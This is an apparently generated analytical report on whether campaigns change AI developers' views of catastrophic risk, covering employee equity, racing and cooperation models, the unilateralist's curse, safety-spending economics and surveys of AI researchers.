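# Changing AI Developers' Views on Catastrophic Risk, and What They Would Give Up for Safety

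## The question and the terms it needs

AI developers are the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the companies that employ them. A few of those companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable current models and are called frontier companies. Executives and researchers at all three have said publicly that AI carries catastrophic risk, meaning a chance that it causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Foundations, campaigners, governments and worried insiders have tried to make developers take that risk more seriously. It is uncertain whether those efforts change what developers believe, and whether developers who believe in the danger give anything up to reduce it.

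Some researchers at AI companies continue their work while warning that AI could kill everyone. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Several researchers who kept their jobs agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and a New York Times story carried by The Irish Times quoted similar fears from staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The chief executives of all three companies had agreed in 2023 that the risk of extinction from AI belongs in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war.

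NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* groups developers' reasons for carrying on into three kinds. Some developers think the benefits justify the risk, some think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and some think a less careful rival would get there first if they stopped. Any of these may be a sound judgement, but they are also comfortable conclusions for people whose income depends on continuing. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people come to believe what is profitable or comfortable for them. The argument alone seldom shows whether someone holds a view through sound judgement or motivated reasoning, since a convenient argument can still be correct. A better test is whether the person's view changes when the profit changes and the evidence stays the same.

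A whole company can show the same tension. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The usual practice in such filings makes this weaker evidence of what the company believes. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks, and a company that leaves one out invites lawsuits if it happens.

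### Who the developers are

A developer may be a researcher who designs experiments, an executive who decides when a model goes on sale, a director who can dismiss that executive, or a company whose owners can replace the directors. Persuading one of them may not persuade the others. Anthropic had to disclose how power is divided within the company before its listing. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* described a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters and is held by a company the seven co-founders own. A trust of five people with no financial stake elects most of the board (four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). Employees' shares carry votes on a narrow set of issues. Amazon owns nearly 15 per cent of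 the company and Google about 14, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026), but strategic partners mostly hold a class of shares that carries no vote except where the law requires one.

A campaigner who convinced every public shareholder of Anthropic would therefore change little as long as the founders disagreed. The influence of employees is harder to judge. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, staff opinion would matter at least in a dispute with the trust. Staff can also threaten to leave or refuse work. After Coxon's resignation, some employees at several companies pressed their executives for a pause, and Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, urged those who remained to think about "how to use your leverage in staying".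 The Irish Times found that many of the executives agreed with their staff about the danger. But the executives also had to weigh planned share offerings, Chinese competitors, and the fear that an agreement among rivals to slow down would break antitrust law.

### Persuasion, incentives and selection

Persuasion changes what someone believes or values through argument, evidence or social contact. Incentives are the pay, penalties, law, status and competition that change what someone gains or loses by an action, whatever they believe. Selection changes a group's average view as people join or leave, without anyone changing their mind.

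Suppose a company announces a three-month delay to its next model so that it can run more safety tests. Perhaps a worrying test result convinced the head of research that she had underrated the danger. Perhaps she still thinks the danger is trivial, but a new law makes the company liable for damage and its lawyers insisted on the delay. Or perhaps she has moved to a competitor, and her successor was worried about catastrophe long before he took the job. The press release is the same in each case, and only later events show which reason was the real one. If she changed her mind, she may carry the new view to her next employer. If the lawyers insisted, the company will probably stop delaying models once the law is repealed. If she was replaced, the company will stay cautious for as long as her successor stays.

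Real cases mix the three, and some visible changes involve no new belief. During the burst of public alarm in September 2026, one Anthropic employee greeted Coxon's statement with the words "It's what we've all been saying". Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, said that people had kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist. If so, much of what looked like persuasion was a change in incentives, because speaking openly had become less risky.

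Selection can also shift the average opinion at a company without anyone changing their mind. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. More than four in five of its staff must have joined in those 21 months, so the average opinion there could have moved a long way in either direction through hiring alone. The company's leaders appear to worry about this. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*, reported that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, feared that people were joining for the wrong reasons. One applicant recalled an interview question about a safety decision that crashed the share price, though two former employees disputed that interviewers ask it, as Mint noted in *Mission vs profit at Anthropic*.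 Amodei also asks recruits to tell the rival companies they turned down why they did so, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reasoning that a rival who hears it five times "gets really sick of it". The recruits are offering reasons, but the pressure comes from the loss of talent, so a rival that responded would be responding mostly to an incentive.

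Honest persuasion gives people true and relevant reasons that they can check, and it still works after they learn who is behind it and why. Manipulation bypasses their judgement, for instance with a slanted selection of evidence, a hidden sponsor or a staged impression that everybody already agrees. Buying agreement means paying people for what they say or do, which may not change what they believe. It can be hard to distinguish from ordinary funding. A foundation that pays a researcher to study AI safety is buying work, but if renewal depends on the researcher's opinions, it is buying those too, even if nobody intends it. According to Mint, some job candidates spend thousands of dollars on interview coaching, and one who admitted that he would be unhappy if the stock fell to zero thought his interviewer disliked the answer. An employer who rewards applicants for professing concern about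 risk will often hear it from insincere applicants as well as sincere ones.

### What developers are paid, and what a pause would stop

Frontier companies pay their staff a salary and equity, which is a stake in the company. Equity takes two main forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the grant, so the holder gains any rise in the share's price after that day. A stock award, or restricted stock unit, is a promise to give the employee a share once they have met certain conditions, usually a period of service. Equity vests when the employee becomes the owner of what the company promised. Someone who resigns before then normally loses the unvested part.

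Anthropic's filing shows how large these stakes can become. Staff held options to buy 1.77 billion shares at an average price of $2.91, plus awards of another 1.03 billion shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*. The company sold its shares to the public at $83 in November 2026. At that price, the options and awards were worth about $232.5 billion, or an average of nearly $44 million per employee, before subtracting what option holders must pay for their shares. The filing does not disclose how this equity is divided among employees. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. The research firm Sacra put the number at roughly 2,800 current and former employees, but it counted only vested equity and assumed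 a lower share price.

Vesting can make quitting expensive. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job at $140,000 to $190,000 a year plus equity, and options granted that year carried an average purchase price of $1.30. If the person hired received 40,000 options (an invented number) vesting in equal parts over four years, leaving after two years would forfeit 20,000 of them. At the offering price each is worth $81.70, so resigning would cost about $1.6 million, or nine to twelve years of salary. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, observed that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they would give up by leaving.

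Vesting is separate from the right to sell. After a listing, insiders usually have to wait some months before selling their shares, a period called a lock-up. Anthropic let non-founder employees sell up to 10 per cent on the first day and up to 35 per cent more after its annual results, while its co-founders must wait up to a year. An employee's shares can therefore be fully vested and worth a fortune while most of that wealth still depends on the share price, which leaves a strong incentive for motivated reasoning.

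A training run is the period, often weeks or months, in which a company uses thousands of specialised chips to adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well on enormous amounts of data and practice tasks. A release gives people outside the company access to the model; it may begin with a few selected customers and widen later. Delaying a release postpones income but lets the company's own engineers keep using the finished model, while halting a training run prevents the next model from being made.

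Halting is also expensive, because the bills for chips and data centres continue. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. The payments due in those twelve months average about $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than the company's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. During a halt, it could still use some of the chips to serve existing customers, and it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the share sale. A halt of some months would therefore have hurt the company without ruining it. An indefinite halt might have ruined it, because most of the commitments were still to come.

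### A scale of safety costs

A safety cost is time, money, market position or career prospects that someone gives up to reduce risk. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and that the company adds up to three dollars for each dollar of vested shares its earliest employees pledge. These gifts may do a great deal of good, but they count as a safety cost only to the extent that the money goes towards making AI safer.

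| Step | What it costs | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a letter | A few minutes, perhaps some standing at work | Any employee or executive |
| Changing research topic | Accumulated expertise, publications, promotion | Researchers, often with a manager's consent |
| Taking lower pay | The gap between two offers | Employees and executives |
| Forfeiting shares | All unvested equity | Anyone who leaves before vesting |
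| Delaying a release | Revenue and market position for the length of the delay | Executives and boards |
| Halting training | The next model, idle equipment, possibly key staff | Executives and boards |
| Closing the company | The whole business | Boards and controlling owners |

The order is rough because the same act can be a larger or smaller sacrifice. Signing a letter is the greatest sacrifice when few others sign. In June 2024, a little over a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter asking companies to give up non-disparagement agreements and not to retaliate against whistleblowers, Digital Trends reported in *AI researchers warn of ‘human extinction’ threat without further oversight*. By September 2026, some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of the letters they had signed. Delays vary too, since a company gives up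 very little by postponing a product that was not ready.

### Stated willingness and observed sacrifice

Stated willingness is what people say or sign that they would accept before they have to give anything up. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems for "as long as is necessary" and would not give in to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Taken literally, that is a promise of unilateral restraint, which means slowing or stopping regardless of what rivals do. But Mowshowitz's impression from reading the company's filing three weeks earlier was that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own and would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in September that the company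 was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. His offer comes close to a conditional commitment, which is a promise to slow or stop only if a stated number of others do so too, although the accounts of the meeting give no number. A company can make such an offer sincerely and never have to act on it if too few rivals slow down.

An observed sacrifice is something that someone has actually given up for safety. It is stronger evidence than a promise because insincere people can make promises as easily as sincere ones, while a real loss deters people who don't care enough. Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles* reports that Meta offered several Anthropic employees tens of millions of dollars and that many stayed. They seem to have accepted lower pay for a mission, but with Anthropic's shares at $83, staying may have been the better-paid choice for some of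 them. The strength of this evidence depends on what they thought they were giving up at the time, which outsiders rarely know.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models of competition help explain why a developer who is convinced of the risk might build anyway, but they cannot identify who is convinced. Surveys record what respondents were willing to say at one moment. In a fast-growing workforce, newcomers can shift the average between two surveys, so researchers would have to question the same people twice to detect persuasion. Experiments come closest to isolating persuasion. If researchers randomly assign who hears an argument, the argument probably caused any later difference between the groups. But the outcome is still a questionnaire answer, and students or members of the public may respond differently from engineers with unvested shares.

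Employees' conduct shows what some of them will give up for safety. Resignations are weaker evidence about those who stay, who may be silent because they are content, bound by confidentiality agreements or waiting for shares to vest. A company's pause usually has several possible causes, including a technical fault, a regulator's interest and bad publicity, and insiders may disagree about which was decisive. Records show what funders and governments spent or enacted and what developers did next, but there is no second industry where they held back to use as a comparison. Other professions have longer histories, which show whether a change of conduct lasted after attention moved on. The comparison with those professions is weakest on money, because few doctors or engineers have had to choose between a safety concern and a shareholding worth many years of salary.

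## Theory: why a convinced developer may still build

A developer who thinks AI may kill everyone still has to decide whether stopping her own work would help. A simple rule illustrates the choice, though few people reason so explicitly. She refrains from building when

p × s × V > C

Here p is the chance of catastrophe if every developer carries on, and s is the share of that risk she removes by refraining. V is the monetary value she places on avoiding the catastrophe, and C is what refraining costs her.

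Suppose a researcher puts p, the probability of catastrophe on the present course, at 10 per cent. Her employer could replace her within weeks, so she thinks that leaving would remove only 1 per cent of the risk. She values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 million, and leaving would cost her $2 million in unvested shares. The expected benefit of leaving is 10% × 1% × $100 million, or $100,000, a twentieth of the cost. If a campaigner convinced her that catastrophe was certain, the benefit would rise to $1 million, still only half the cost.

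A joint halt by the frontier companies changes the calculation much more. If it halved the risk, s would be 50 per cent, and the benefit would be $5 million even with p back at 10 per cent. That figure applies to her only if the halt depends on her taking part. If it would go ahead without her, she does better by letting others bear the cost. Some proposals therefore have employees sign pledges that take effect only once enough colleagues have signed.

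| What changes | p | s | V | C | Benefit of refraining | Does she refrain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 1% | $100m | $2m | $100,000 | No |
| Persuasion about the danger | 100% | 1% | $100m | $2m | $1m | No |
| Persuasion about what matters | 10% | 1% | $8bn | $2m | $8m | Yes |
| Coordination | 10% | 50% | $100m | $2m | $5m | Yes |
| Incentives | 10% | 1% | $100m | $50,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

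Persuasion can raise p only to 100 per cent, so someone who already puts it at 10 per cent can become at most ten times more worried, but V has no upper limit. A person who values each of the world's eight billion lives at one dollar has a V of $8 billion, and she would give up the $2 million even if her leaving removed only a third of 1 per cent of the risk. A strong altruist can therefore refrain alone where a colleague who is only frightened would not. Incentives can lower C without changing anyone's opinion, for example if a company let departing staff keep most of their unvested shares.

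s can also be zero or negative. Developers who continue because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first are making a claim about s, as are executives who say no company can slow down alone. A cautious researcher who expects a reckless replacement believes that leaving would add to the risk, so a higher p or V gives her more reason to stay. Two equally frightened employees can therefore reach opposite decisions, and a campaign that tells them only how dangerous AI is will not settle their disagreement.

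### Knowing the risk and taking it anyway

Katja Grace's *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) argues that clear proof that an AI system could cause extinction would not be enough to stop people from building it, even though almost nobody wants humanity to die out. Most of the harm from extinction would fall on other people, so someone who gains from a dangerous system will accept more risk than is good for humanity as a whole.

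One of her examples is a client who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client believes that handing money and work to such systems is slowly taking power away from humanity, and cares about this. But hiring the AI lawyer adds very little to that process and saves the client $9,900. In another example, closer to a developer's position, someone must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call the project off, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this model is the dangerous one. They value humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their career. Removing a 1 per cent risk is therefore worth less to them than a tenth of their career, and they would lose more than that by calling off the project.

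If a person expects others to deploy the system anyway, her own restraint prevents even less harm. AI Impacts adds that many people care little about the distant future and value benefits to themselves far above benefits to strangers, and that the harm may arrive decades after the decision. The point about delay applies less to researchers who expect catastrophe within ten years, because they would expect to die in it too. Even so, self-preservation gives the researcher in the first example little reason to leave. If she values her own life at $10 million, the improvement in her chance of survival is worth $10,000 to her.

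### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety level, wins. Capability decides most races when μ is large, but a team can greatly improve its chances by skimping on safety when μ is small.

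The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

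In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team trims its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each race that it wins instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. Against this, the trim adds ε to the chance of disaster in every race the team would have won anyway, which is one race in n when there are n teams. The gain and loss balance at

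safety level = μ / (e × n)

or at total safety if that fraction exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, both choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity falls to one half, both choose total safety and the danger disappears.

Every team in this race knows the exact probability, p, that its AI will cause a disaster. The teams accept even odds of disaster because each of them dislikes losing so much. Persuading them about p would therefore change nothing, but changing their values could, because enmity, e, depends on how bad losing to a rival seems compared with a disaster. Suppose a team scores its own success at 1, and both a rival's success and a disaster at 0, so that e = 1. If it comes to see disaster as far worse and scores it at −9, the gap between its own success and a rival's is only a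 tenth of the gap between its own success and disaster, and e falls to 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so their formulas describe what happens when all the teams change their minds, but not when only one does.

The model's most surprising result is that more information can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero when nobody knows any team's capability, 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent when everyone knows everything. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, a strong leader also cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. It chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up would not want to undercut it, which equals its lead divided by e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a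 lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

Secrecy about capabilities does not always reduce risk in this model. When both μ and e are one half, two teams face a 67 per cent risk if capabilities are public knowledge and 78 per cent if they are private. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can obstruct the trust that rivals need for an agreement. Their teams choose once and never see how rivals respond, whereas real companies watch each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms in a longer race, while a threshold of safe capability rises at a fixed rate. Two tied firms both pause when they are slightly above the threshold and race when they are far above it. Each can pause because it knows that if it does not, both will race later. This threat works best when firms can see what their rivals are doing. *Prizes,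 Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that firms can keep racing forever when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. The level of danger therefore matters more in their model than for the researcher with unvested shares, probably because each of the two firms controls a large part of the total risk. Its s is therefore large, whereas hers was 1 per cent. If so, persuading the head of a leading company of the danger should have more effect than persuading one of its engineers, at least when few rivals remain.

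Beliefs about the prize for winning also matter. In a model of competing countries, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a mutual pause on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) becomes easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither side is sure there is a race to win. Campaigners could therefore encourage restraint by casting doubt on the size of the prize or on whether anyone can win it, without mentioning the danger. Companies that tell investors the prize will be enormous discourage restraint.

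### Responsible development as a collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) what would let companies escape such a race. They treated responsible development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by defecting. Companies cooperate, in their sense, when they keep up an acceptable level of work on safety, security and social impact, and they can still compete on everything else.

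In most industries, customers, courts and regulators punish careless firms. Askell and colleagues expect these pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. A large enough disaster would also exceed what any company or insurer could pay, and the threat of a lawsuit gives developers no added reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

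They describe the choice with four payoffs. A company receives *a* if both companies cooperate, *b* if it cooperates and the other defects, *c* if it defects and the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. If t is the chance it gives to the other cooperating, it should cooperate when

t × a + (1 − t) × b > t × c + (1 − t) × d

Each of their five factors changes one term.

| Factor | What it means | What could strengthen it |
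|---|---|---|
| High trust | A larger t | Openness about plans and safety work |
| Shared upside | A larger *a* | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | A smaller loss at *b* | Customers who reward the careful company even when its rival races |
| Low advantage | A smaller *c* | Fines and liability for companies that cut corners |
| Shared downside | A smaller *d* | Liability, or better evidence of the harm a race would do |

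Some invented payoffs show how the factors depend on each other. Let *a* be 3, *b* 0, *c* 4 and *d* 1. Racing then has an expected payoff exactly 1 higher than cooperating, however much the companies trust each other. If customers start to desert any company that races against a careful rival, so that *c* falls from 4 to 2, cooperation becomes the better choice once *t* exceeds 50 per cent. If both companies then become convinced that a mutual race is worth only 0.25, *t* needs to be only just over 20 per cent. If *c* were still 4, racing would have the higher expected payoff even with that conviction. In this example, persuasion reduces the trust needed for cooperation only after some other change has removed the reward for cheating.

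Fear can also work against cooperation. A company that becomes more worried about AI may also worry more about what a careless rival would do with a lead. That makes *b* worse, and the company may race to keep the rival from getting ahead. Askell and colleagues warn that this can happen when companies disagree about the danger. The less cautious ones see little harm in pressing ahead, so the cautious ones don't expect others to hold back in return. Persuading only the companies that are already the most careful could widen that disagreement.

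The account holds only if coming first is valuable, but Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better, since they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also simplify by treating cooperation as all or nothing and assuming each company can see clearly what the other does. Real companies may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. But companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward and punish each other, which makes cooperation easier than in a single encounter.

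### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement about safety would be dangerous even if nobody were competing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group whose members can each act alone tends to do harmful things too often. This is the unilateralist's curse, and it happens because the member who most underestimates the harm decides for everyone.

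Suppose ten developers consider a system that is in fact too dangerous to build. Each judges independently and has a 90 per cent chance of abstaining. The chance that all ten abstain is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. In the other 65 per cent of cases at least one goes ahead, and if one builder is enough to cause a catastrophe, the others' caution does not prevent it. In general, if each of N people has a chance q of wrongly going ahead, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone cares only about the common good, so selfishness plays no part in this result.

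If ten developers each independently have a 90 per cent chance of abstaining, the chance that all of them abstain is 35 per cent. Persuading one developer to abstain for certain raises that chance to only 39 per cent, while making all ten 99 per cent likely to abstain raises it to about 90 per cent. A campaign that persuades most of the industry but misses its most confident members may therefore achieve little.

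The assumption of independence overstates the risk that someone will build. AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If all ten always agreed, the chance that they would all hold back would be 90 per cent. But competition can link their decisions in a different way, if one company's decision to build gives the others a reason to follow.

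Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share their evidence, leave the decision to a vote or an existing institution, or discount their own optimism. Someone who finds that she alone favours going ahead should suspect that she has made the largest mistake. In one of their examples, with four decision-makers, each should act only if the project's estimated net benefit is at least as large as the typical error in their estimates.

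The curse can also prevent restraint. When an agreement needs everyone's consent, the member who thinks worst of it can block it, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution. One company could likewise block a pause that requires every frontier company to sign. Bostrom and colleagues also raise the objection to their own advice that many lone dissenters in history did good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that objection to defend unilateral action. The objection applies to AI companies too, because a rule against acting alone would restrain an employee who wants to publish a warning as well as an executive who wants to release a risky model.

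### What society should spend

An economist can also ask how much safety would be worth buying if one decision-maker chose for everybody. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculated this for the United States, taking existential risk to mean human extinction. People in his model divide their income between consumption and safety. Spending on safety lowers the chance that everyone dies, and he finds the point at which another dollar would do as much good in either use. At that point

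safety spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 per cent. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, which is about 180 times one person's yearly consumption. With a 1 per cent risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, the formula implies that safety spending should be 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or about 1.8 per cent of consumption.

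The best level of safety spending is much higher in Jones's full model. His main case assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction that arrives once, after ten years, and gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and devoting one full year's national income to safety would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of national income every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67 per cent. Counting the welfare of as many future people as are alive today raises the best level of spending to 29.5 per cent.

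Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the calculation ten million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of national income. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of runs, but zero in 33.1 per cent, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In his main case, lowering the assumed initial risk to 0.1 per cent is enough to bring the best level of spending down to zero.

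A company choosing only for itself would spend far less on safety than society should. Suppose that $1 billion of safety work lowers the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $1,000 to each person. For about 340 million Americans it comes to $340 billion, so the country should fund the work. For Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees it comes to $5.3 million, so a company that counted only its employees' safety would refuse. Both calculations use the same estimate of the risk, so a company can spend far less than society needs even if its beliefs about the risk are correct. Jones calls the external effects of the AI companies' actions huge, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

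Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (slides dated earlier than the paper they discuss), doubted that safety spending can be separated so neatly from AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how companies build AI, or how fast, so they mean giving up some progress as well as money. Lashkari also questioned the expert surveys behind the risk estimates and asked what makes the companies' private decisions inefficient. The calculation with Anthropic's employees gives one answer, but it leaves out customers, lawsuits and conscience, all of which could lead the company to spend more.

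A developer may also build because she thinks the gamble is good for everyone. In a separate set of slides, Jones (2025) considered a technology that brings very fast growth and a one-time chance of killing everybody. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's welfare, they should accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. If each further doubling adds less, the acceptable risk falls to 2 per cent or less. But if AI would also halve death rates from other causes, the acceptable risk in this second case rises to about 25 per cent. Two developers who agree on the danger can therefore disagree about building because they differ on how much extra wealth is worth or how far AI would reduce other deaths.

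### What the models leave out

In these models, beliefs are mostly fixed inputs that determine what people do. In practice, C may affect p. Through motivated reasoning, a researcher could lower their estimate of the danger as they stand to lose more by acting on it. A change in pay or vesting rules might then change opinions as well as conduct. Competition may have a similar effect on governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

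The decision rule also counts lowering the risk as the only benefit of refusing. Many people avoid taking part in something they consider wrong even when it will happen without them, so they gain something from refusing that does not depend on s. If the researcher in the first example would pay $2.5 million to avoid helping cause a catastrophe, she leaves even when her departure changes nothing. Persuading her of the danger could then work after all, because she may feel no guilt about her job until she believes it is dangerous.

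Her refusal may also influence others. If two colleagues also resign, s could be three times what she assumed, and it could be larger still if her resignation starts a public argument. Reputation changes the company's calculation in a similar way. If a delay would cost $50 million in sales, but managers learn that carrying on would drive away researchers who would cost $60 million to replace, staff pressure has made caution the cheaper choice.

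Askell and colleagues analysed companies as though they cared only about profit. They said they did not find this assumption plausible but used it because it gave a worst case. They added that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. If executives learn from such analyses that every rival will race, they have less reason to trust an offer to slow down, which makes a race more likely.

Experiments can test how real people behave under the pressures described in the models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which human players chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from then on. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the two-player game, explains that the unsafe choice always pays more in the current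 round but adds to the chance that a player who finishes ahead will lose everything. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. This suggests that the same person might act cautiously in a company with a comfortable lead but recklessly in one that is trying to catch up. However, the players risked only their own winnings, so the game does not show how they would behave if other people's lives were at stake.

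## Surveys of what AI researchers believe about risk

Researchers who have never thought about catastrophic risk have more room to change their estimates than those who already put it at 10 per cent, so anyone funding persuasion should find out how many there are of each. Katja Grace has run the longest series of surveys. She polled published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on her methods.

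### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

In 2023 Grace's team asked researchers how likely AI progress was to wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high estimates.

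Researchers answered the fourth round in December 2024, and Grace's team published the results in September 2026. The median estimate had doubled to 10 per cent and the mean had reached 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When the team pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. A quarter of researchers gave 1 per cent or less, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

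The doubled median makes the change look larger than it probably was. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10 per cent, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when the share answering 10 or more rises from 49 to 51 per cent. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, already gave at least 10 per cent. The mean rose by only about two points. Selection could explain part of that rise, because the 2024 round invited people who had published in 2023, and newcomers to the field may have been more worried than existing researchers.

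Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited in 2024 replied, and 1,580 replies remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. If 30 of every 100 invited researchers saw at least a 10 per cent risk and were twice as likely to reply as the other 70, they would make up 46 per cent of the replies. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is some reassurance, but nobody can check whether the people who didn't reply held different opinions.

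Wording also affects the answers. In the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, they answered 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so most of that 56-year gap probably comes from how people understood the questions. Wording can presumably change estimates of extinction risk too. Some experts decline to give an estimate. When Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put the risk before 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent, others called it low, and a third group thought too little is known for an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

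The definition of catastrophe can change the result even more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of them more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if society carried on as usual. The examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. A severe cyberattack might cause a loss of that size without threatening humanity's survival, so the experts could give these ratings and still think extinction very unlikely.

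### What worries them most

Researchers who consider extinction possible may still spend little time worrying about it. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers an open question in June and July 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They analysed replies from 4,260 people, 77 per cent of whom worked in universities or research organisations. Only about 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs.

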